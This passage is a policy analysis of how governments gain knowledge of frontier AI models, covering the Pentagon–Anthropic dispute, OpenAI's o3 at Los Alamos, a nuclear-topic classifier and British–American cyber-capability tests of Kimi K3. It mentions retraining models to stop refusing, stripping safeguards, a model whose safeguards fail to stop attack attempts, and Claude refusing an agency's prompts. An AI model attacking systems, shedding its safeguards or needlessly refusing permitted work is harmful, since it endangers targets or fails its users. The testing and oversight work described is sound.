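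The Pentagon's central fear, which its lawyers put to Lin's court, was that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. This is technically possible, and ordinary testing might miss it. Anthropic's signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented such a change, but access to the model's internals would have given the department a better chance of finding it. The same risk exists with every other supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

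### What the dispute did to the military's knowledge

The Pentagon had people who could judge Claude, but their knowledge does not seem to have reached the officials who decided to exclude it. Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that neither could happen. A deployed Claude model does not change, and an update means training a new model, which the department tests before using it. An engineer who had worked on the deployment could have corrected these claims, and the government later backed away from most of them. Department rules also required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation to exclude Anthropic cited one from the chief information officer.

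The military was probably less able to adapt the models than to judge them. Its request for "minimal refusal rates" suggests this, because it would have had less need to ask the developer if it could retrain a model itself. The public health agency likewise needed Anthropic's help to stop Claude from rejecting its prompts.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude. It already had contracts with three competitors, one of which signed a new agreement within hours. Defence staff also had AI tools available through GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of them had used by May. Replacing Claude in systems built around it took longer. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Contractors also had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. When a supplier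 changes, staff lose much of what they have learned about how the old model fails, and they have to repeat their tests on the new one.

The Pentagon also lost one of its four paid sources of forecasts and briefings shortly before Anthropic's important announcement of Mythos on 7 April. News reports soon indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos, so the government still had some view of Anthropic's work. CAISI also kept its testing agreement with the company, although Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) warned that the dispute might complicate it.

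The dispute may do its most lasting harm by making developers less willing to tell the military about their models' weaknesses. A supplier's most useful warning to a commander is that its model isn't ready for a particular job. Anthropic gave this warning and then received a label meant for saboteurs. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. The dispute won't silence every developer, since a company can still give a warning and then sign the contract. But an engineer posted to a military command now has a reason to play down a model's weaknesses, so the officers there will need their own tests to find them.

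## Models inside the American nuclear weapons laboratories

In May 2025, two months before the Pentagon announced its contracts with AI companies, OpenAI delivered the weights of a closed model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The laboratory works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its experience with the model is useful evidence of what a government gains from having its own copy of a closed model.

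### OpenAI's model on Venado

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (30 January 2025) set out a plan with Microsoft to put o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI eventually supplied o3, the successor to o1. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights.

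Los Alamos had always intended to move Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that it had done so "earlier this year" and that the machine was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August. The move cut off several unclassified projects that had relied on the machine. Venado's work now includes studies of how plutonium ages. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet, and staff type questions to o3 from their desks, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

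The government therefore has its own copy of the weights, and OpenAI has no obvious way to switch the model off or read what people ask it. The announcements by Los Alamos and OpenAI don't mention whether laboratory staff may inspect the weights or train the model further on classified data. Whoever administers a computer can normally read its files, which would amount to white-box access, but encryption could prevent this or a contract could forbid it.

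OpenAI kept some say over how the laboratories use the model. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. On a closed network, the company would depend on those researchers, or on the laboratory's honesty, to learn whether anyone had gone beyond the agreed uses.

Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes another, more ordinary arrangement, in which employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions of a separate copy of ChatGPT in the laboratory's own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The model still runs on Microsoft's hardware.

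Scientists took to the Los Alamos system quickly. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised how fast people "became dependent on it". OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum of understanding that the company and the department signed in December 2025 to exchange information and discuss further projects. The memorandum supports the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up research with AI. Scientific American reported that seven of the programme's 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security.

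Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vox expected them in summer 2026, but NNSA (2026) puts full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI appears to have announced a model newer than o3 for Venado. If the laboratories still rely on o3, their scientists are using a much older model than the ones AISI tests.

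### A classifier for nuclear questions

NNSA has also helped Anthropic build a safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. NNSA and Anthropic then developed a classifier, a program to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

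Each side had information it was reluctant to share. NNSA knows which details would bring someone closer to a bomb, but explaining why they matter could reveal the secret. Anthropic had real conversations with users, whose privacy it wanted to protect. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how they got round this:

1. NNSA drew up a list of signs that a nuclear conversation might be dangerous.
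2. Anthropic and its government partners developed the classifier from that list.
3. They tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of users' conversations.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly and helped refine it.

This method let NNSA mark a verdict as wrong without explaining the weapons physics behind the correction, so Anthropic learned where the boundary was but not necessarily the reasons for it.

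The classifier was 96 per cent accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). On 300 prompts, that means about 12 mistakes, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether they were missed dangerous prompts or false alarms. If half the prompts were dangerous, the classifier could have caught 92 per cent of them with no false alarms, or caught all of them but wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the harmless ones.

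The difference matters far more in real use, where dangerous conversations are rare. Among 100,000 nuclear conversations of which 10 are dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent would produce about 8,000 false alarms. Even if the system raised no false alarms on 150 harmless test prompts, its actual rate could be as high as about 2 per cent, which would produce about 2,000. Someone would have to review the flagged conversations, or the system would have to block them, frustrating many students and engineers. Artificial prompts may also be easier to classify than questions from a spy posing as a student.

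Conversations with real users are therefore a better test. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company has deployed the classifier on conversations with Claude and that early data suggests it works well, though this is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. Anthropic also planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, so that other companies could build similar filters with NNSA.

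The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so Anthropic could presumably have kept using it after President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to drop the company's products. Anthropic would still need NNSA's help to update the list of warning signs.

The laboratories and OpenAI have also learned from each other. Before the Venado agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI planned to study whether GPT-4o helped people carry out and troubleshoot safe biological procedures in a real laboratory. Los Alamos supplied the biologists and laboratory space that OpenAI needed to judge whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. At a later event across nine national laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave the developers structured feedback.

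The scientists learned where the models were useful and where they failed, which is practical knowledge of how to use and measure a model. Public accounts contain little evidence that they learned how OpenAI trains its models. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that, for the first time on such a scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

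### The proposal for government-run models

OpenAI wants the government to have many more machines like Venado. In an October submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, warned of a growing shortage of AI chips in the government's classified clouds. The submission proposes a "Classified Stargate", named after OpenAI's own data centre programme, in which private investors and government partners would build classified data centres for government AI. The government could then work "outside of hyperscaler constraints", meaning without depending on the largest cloud companies.

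The proposal covers buildings and chips, and does not offer to hand over model weights or let officials alter them. OpenAI would also benefit considerably, since a government with more computers could buy more AI and rely less on the cloud companies that compete with OpenAI.

In a May letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) asked for dedicated computing power "available under government control" and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency oil stocks. He presents Los Alamos as a rare case where the government had a suitable machine ready when a new model arrived. Models improve within months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. The wait for Mission and Vision supports that argument.

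In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) goes further, arguing that the government should run open-weight models on isolated networks, train them further on classified data and leave the developer out entirely. Grogan says the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic "does not arise when the government controls the weights". Grogan treats OpenAI's October submission as a step towards this, along with the company's August 2025 release of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but this reads too much into the submission, where the relevant paragraph is about data centres.

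### Whether holding the weights ends disputes over use

Grogan is largely right about a good open-weight model that the government already has. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use and modification, so the terms leave little to argue about. Refusals would be a minor obstacle, because a government could train the model not to refuse requests in sensitive fields, as OpenAI did with versions of gpt-oss to see what an attacker could do. The developer also could not withdraw the model overnight, the way Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

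The claim is much weaker for closed models such as o3, because having a copy of the weights doesn't give a laboratory the right to use them however it wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a counterexample, because the two sides fought over the contract even though Anthropic could not shut down a model it had delivered. If Los Alamos used o3 for something OpenAI had not approved, OpenAI might never find out, but the laboratory could still be breaching its agreement.

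| Arrangement | Can the developer cut off the current model? | May the government alter it? | What limits its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model in a commercial cloud | Usually | Only through tools the supplier offers | Contract, safeguards and access to the service |
| Closed model on a government machine | Not easily | Depends on the contract | Contract and the model's trained refusals |
| Open-weight model on a government machine | No | Yes, under a permissive licence | Mainly the law and the government's own rules |

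Updates also give the developer influence, because a copy on a closed network goes out of date and the company can refuse to deliver a newer model even if it can't take back the old one. Lehane's letter called o3 "then-frontier" only a year after its delivery to Los Alamos. In its programme for other countries, OpenAI plans a review before deployment because some advanced models may be too risky for certain sites. If it applied a similar rule in the United States, each new delivery would be a chance to renegotiate.

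Open-weight models have a milder form of the same problem, since no company has to release another one. They may also be less capable than the best closed models, as AISI and CAISI found when they tested Kimi K3. Grogan accepts that most of the leading open-weight reasoning models come from China, which makes them an awkward foundation for American weapons research. A defence agency might reasonably accept the conditions attached to a closed model to get one that is more capable.

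Running a model also takes people. Lehane's letter counts technical operators as part of the computing reserve, along with chips, buildings and energy. OpenAI already had researchers with clearances to advise the laboratories, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Grogan therefore goes too far in contending that commercial developers' staff are unsuited to classified work and that companies would need years of reorganisation to fix this. But if only a handful of OpenAI's people can both enter the building and repair the system, the government depends on them even though it owns the computer.

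The shortage of expertise would hurt retraining most. Training a model to stop refusing requests is fairly easy, but adding a difficult skill requires good data, suitable software and engineers who know which settings to try. Los Alamos is better placed than most agencies to do this. It has an office for national security AI, and Vox reports that records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI, though Vox does not identify the model. After retraining a model, the staff would have to test it again, since training for one task can damage performance on another.

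The Venado supercomputer has 2,560 combined processors for running AI, a small fraction of what leading developers use to train frontier models. A government could therefore control every copy of a model and still lack the computing power to build a better one.

If the government managed without developers, disagreements over how to use the models would continue inside the state. The public learned about the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely because a company outside the government objected. On a classified network with no outside supplier, it would fall to inspectors, courts, Congress and the laboratory's own staff to object, and they would need to know what the model was doing.

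### The risk of another copy

For the developer, the main drawback of this arrangement is that the weights could be stolen from one more place. Los Alamos has strong protection against theft over the internet, and it is used to guarding secrets that foreign governments want. But isolation does not stop a trusted insider. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb. The weights could also be stolen in transit each time they are delivered.

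A laboratory's copy of a model's weights raises the risk of theft proportionally more when the developer protects its own copy well. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and an independent 1 per cent chance of stealing them from the laboratory, the combined chance is 10.9 per cent, so the laboratory's copy adds little. If the developer cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the laboratory's copy nearly doubles the total, to about 2 per cent.

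At present, the developers' own copies of their models are probably easier to steal than the one at Los Alamos. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most AI companies at the second or third of RAND's five security levels. It argues that stopping the most capable states requires the fifth, which could take five years of research and development to reach. On those figures, the added risk from Los Alamos looks acceptable, especially for a model as old as o3. The risk would be harder to accept if OpenAI sent its newest model to dozens of classified data centres, because their security would probably vary and a thief would need to get into only one.

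## Learning without the developer's permission

Los Alamos needed OpenAI's agreement to get a copy of o3. With an open-weight model, a government can download the weights, keep them indefinitely and publish its findings without asking anyone. By the time Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, CAISI had already evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

### How AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3

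UK AISI and CAISI published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch, before the model's weights were public. Moonshot had promised the weights for 27 July, and until then outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that Moonshot kept to that date. The testers therefore almost certainly used a copy running on someone else's computers.

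The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of what they called K3's "hosting setup", which they did not explain. One possible reason is that whoever hosts a model can read the testers' private questions. The host could also have closed the institutes' account. They needed someone else's permission until 27 July.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each into a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Most of the results below come from the assessment. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*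 (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | Never | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

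The code execution result is the most reliable, since luck can't plausibly explain a difference between none and 20. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 would be weak evidence by itself, but K3 also got six steps further into the network. But all 41 tasks concern one piece of software, and K3 might do better or worse at other kinds of hacking, so the institutes gave its overall cyber rating a wide margin of error. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

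### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts may have a true success rate higher or lower than 10 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. The exact interval runs from about 0 to 45 per cent for one success in ten, and from 26 to 88 per cent for six in ten. These ranges overlap, but the overlap doesn't show whether two models with these results differ.

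K3 succeeded once and one closed model succeeded six times, in 20 attempts between them. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.057), which is just above the conventional limit of 5 per cent.

The figure is about 2 per cent when K3 is compared with the closed model that succeeded seven times. But picking the best performer after seeing the results makes the gap look more certain than it is. The completed attacks suggest that K3 was well behind, but ExploitBench and the average number of steps are stronger evidence.

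More attempts would have given much stronger evidence. With the same success rates over 20 attempts each, p would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Ten successes in 100 attempts would put K3's true rate between about 5 and 18 per cent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of an attempt of this length at about $85 for two older Claude models and $46 for GLM-5.2, so 100 attempts would cost less than $10,000.

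AISI normally makes ten attempts per model on this network, even with models it can run freely, so access did not determine the number of attempts in this case. Access can easily determine the number for an unreleased closed model, because the developer controls how long testing lasts and how many copies run at once. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, so a four-day test would have room for about six attempts if the developer allowed only one at a time. Even if all six failed, the model's true success rate could be as high as 46 per cent. With 100 failures, that upper limit would fall below 4 per cent.

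The difference matters because governments often want to rule out a dangerous ability, and an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts.

### What open weights add and what they leave out

Once a government has the weights, it can run as many tests as its computers allow. It can host the model privately, so no data goes back to the developer and staff can ask classified questions that they would not send to a company's servers. The developer can't change or withdraw the copy, so staff can repeat a test on the same model a year later. They also avoid the problem Huawei's inspectors had in matching what they inspected to the product in use, because the file they download is the product. However, a company that hosts the model for others may run an altered version.

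Staff can also fine-tune the model, which could help explain why K3 never achieved code execution. They can look for internal signs of deception or sandbagging, practise removing safeguards, and learn to contain an agent without using a developer's most dangerous model. AISI's model transparency team uses open weights for this kind of research. An access agreement could allow all of this, but none of Britain's published memoranda commits a developer to providing weights.

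Governments can also use open models to estimate how long they have to prepare. In July AISI matched leading open-weight models with closed models of similar hacking ability and compared their release dates. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as a closed model released four months earlier, and on simulated networks the gap was nearly seven months. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did little to improve the open models' performance for the tests, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller.

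The next Moonshot model confirmed that the delay was short. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, with Mythos 5, which Washington had in June barred foreigners from using. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

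With ten attempts each, the true success rates could be from 7 to 65 per cent for Kimi and from 3 to 56 per cent for Mythos 5, so either model may be considerably better than the other even though they performed "comparably". Still, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos 5 within about five months. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, although the newest OpenAI models had.

In July, K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on about half the tasks. An official who studied only K3 would have missed that capability. Officials also can't learn from open weights about the filters and monitors that a closed developer runs around its models.

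An open-weight release can also leave the training data and development history unclear, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Testers could look for resemblances between the two models, but Moonshot's records would be much better evidence, because a model can also pick up another's phrasing from text on the internet.

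Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve them. A government without those chips has to use a hosting company, which may keep logs and impose its own limits.

### Britain's hardware plan

Britain is spending heavily on chips and computers. Four days before the June export directive, it published UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which promises more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* treats it as a way to gain more control over AI, and so do ministers, but most of the money is for hardware:

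| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| A national AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million |
| A venture fund for hardware companies | Up to £150 million |
| Research and development of AI chips | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security | £18 million |

Skills account for about 7 per cent of the total. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the money pays for bursaries in subjects such as electronic engineering, a £12 million doctoral centre in chip design, and support for 500 PhD students. This training will teach people to design processors, which is useful, but not to test a frontier model or judge a developer's safety claims. The supercomputer could help more, because British researchers could run large open-weight models on it without a foreign cloud company, though not until 2030.

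The June directive made the plan's limits clearer. In July the House of Commons science committee called for a realistic plan for sovereign capabilities. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that Britain could otherwise lose access "at the whim of its partners", Computer Weekly reported. Researchers had told MPs the day before the committee's report that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). More British chips would not have restored AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

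### Learning from another government

A government can also learn from people who already test models. On 25 May 2026, Britain and Australia signed a memorandum under which AISI and the new Australian AI Safety Institute will exchange information on frontier models, share findings and do research together. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement will "open the door to staff exchanges", but gives no numbers or dates.

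The exchanges could be the most valuable part for Australia, whose institute was still being set up. A visitor who spends six months with the team that built a simulated network can learn more than the written method for scoring attacks on it, such as which early designs failed, how to recognise a model that is cheating, and what to do when an agent reaches the live internet. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists building technical capability among the hoped-for benefits.

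The memorandum does not give Australia access to any company's models. A developer could reasonably object if AISI let a visiting official use an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, and the US government might object too. Open-weight models suit joint work because both institutes can use them freely.

### Training a national model

The only sure way to learn how to train a model is to train one, and many governments now pay for national models. But Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier capability. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they take as the normal unit for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which a group of British companies is using to build an open-weight model, draws about 5 megawatts.

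Even the richest programmes depend on other countries. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, but it uses American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. If the partner's engineers do the difficult work, the host country may get a model but learn little about how to build one.

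Older models are much cheaper to reproduce. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million to reproduce in 2026, which is less than CAISI's annual budget. The model could not compete with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the staff who trained it would have chosen data, watched training runs fail and found out why. They would come closer to the contributory expertise that officials usually lack. They still would not know the unpublished methods that give leading developers their advantage, or the problems that appear only with 100,000 chips.

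### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Since most countries can't build frontier models, Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to combine several cheaper protections. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column is an inference about what a government would learn from each.

| Protection | Cost | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | How to install, operate and adapt a model |
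| Control of data and legal power to audit systems in use | Modest | How AI behaves in public services |
| Open-weight models fine-tuned for national needs | Under $10 million per model | How further training changes a model |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | What models can do and whether a developer's claims are sound |

They also recommend that governments use diplomacy to seek standing assurances of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. Small states could share computers and testing centres. Important organisations should have two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. They should also keep an open-weight model on their own machines as a fallback and regularly practise switching to it. Basic cybersecurity comes before much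 of this, because most AI-enabled attacks still exploit unpatched systems and weak passwords.

The advice about suppliers is the hardest to follow. The two producer countries are the United States and China, and few Western defence ministries would send sensitive work to a service in China. A downloaded Chinese model avoids that problem, but political decisions could still limit access to such models. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta opposed restrictions, arguing that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' own. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the open models, lobbied for restrictions. China could also stop its companies from releasing future weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping lawful copies, along with enough computing power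 to run them.

Their strategy is mainly about keeping services running, and a hospital can use an open-weight model for years without anyone on its staff understanding it. But they conclude that dependent states most need the ability to evaluate, contain and operate the models they can get, so the last row of the table is the best place to start. A country that buys the computers first won't know which model to run on them, and won't find out whether its fallback is good enough until it needs it.

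### Whether closed models get too much attention

In June, RUSI published an objection to the whole contest over access. Hurel, who also led RUSI's work on the Access–Risk Matrix, called the focus on closed models "myopia". Hurel argues that what an AI system can do depends heavily on the operator's skill, the software around the model and the available infrastructure. The group that attacked about thirty organisations in 2025 used a model that anyone could buy and directed it with the group's own software. Pre-release tests also have limits, because performance on a benchmark may not carry over to a real operation. A government that concentrates on negotiating for access to Mythos may neglect its testers, their tools and the unpatched computers in its own ministries.

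The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could have used some of the five months before it got Mythos to build a simulated network and practise on open-weight models. The rapid arrival of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a government that can't get access to one closed model will soon be able to study something similar.

But skilled staff still need to study the strongest models. Even good testers with excellent tools could not have learned from K3 in July what the best closed models could do to a browser. Hurel largely concedes this, accepting that closed models still had an advantage in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit flaws, and that outside evaluators will need more access as models improve.

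RUSI's argument works better as advice on what to pay for first than as a reason to stop asking for access to closed models, whose main value to a government is early warning. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Officials who can test the closed models now have until then to find and repair the systems most at risk, while those who wait for open-weight models will start at the same time as attackers.
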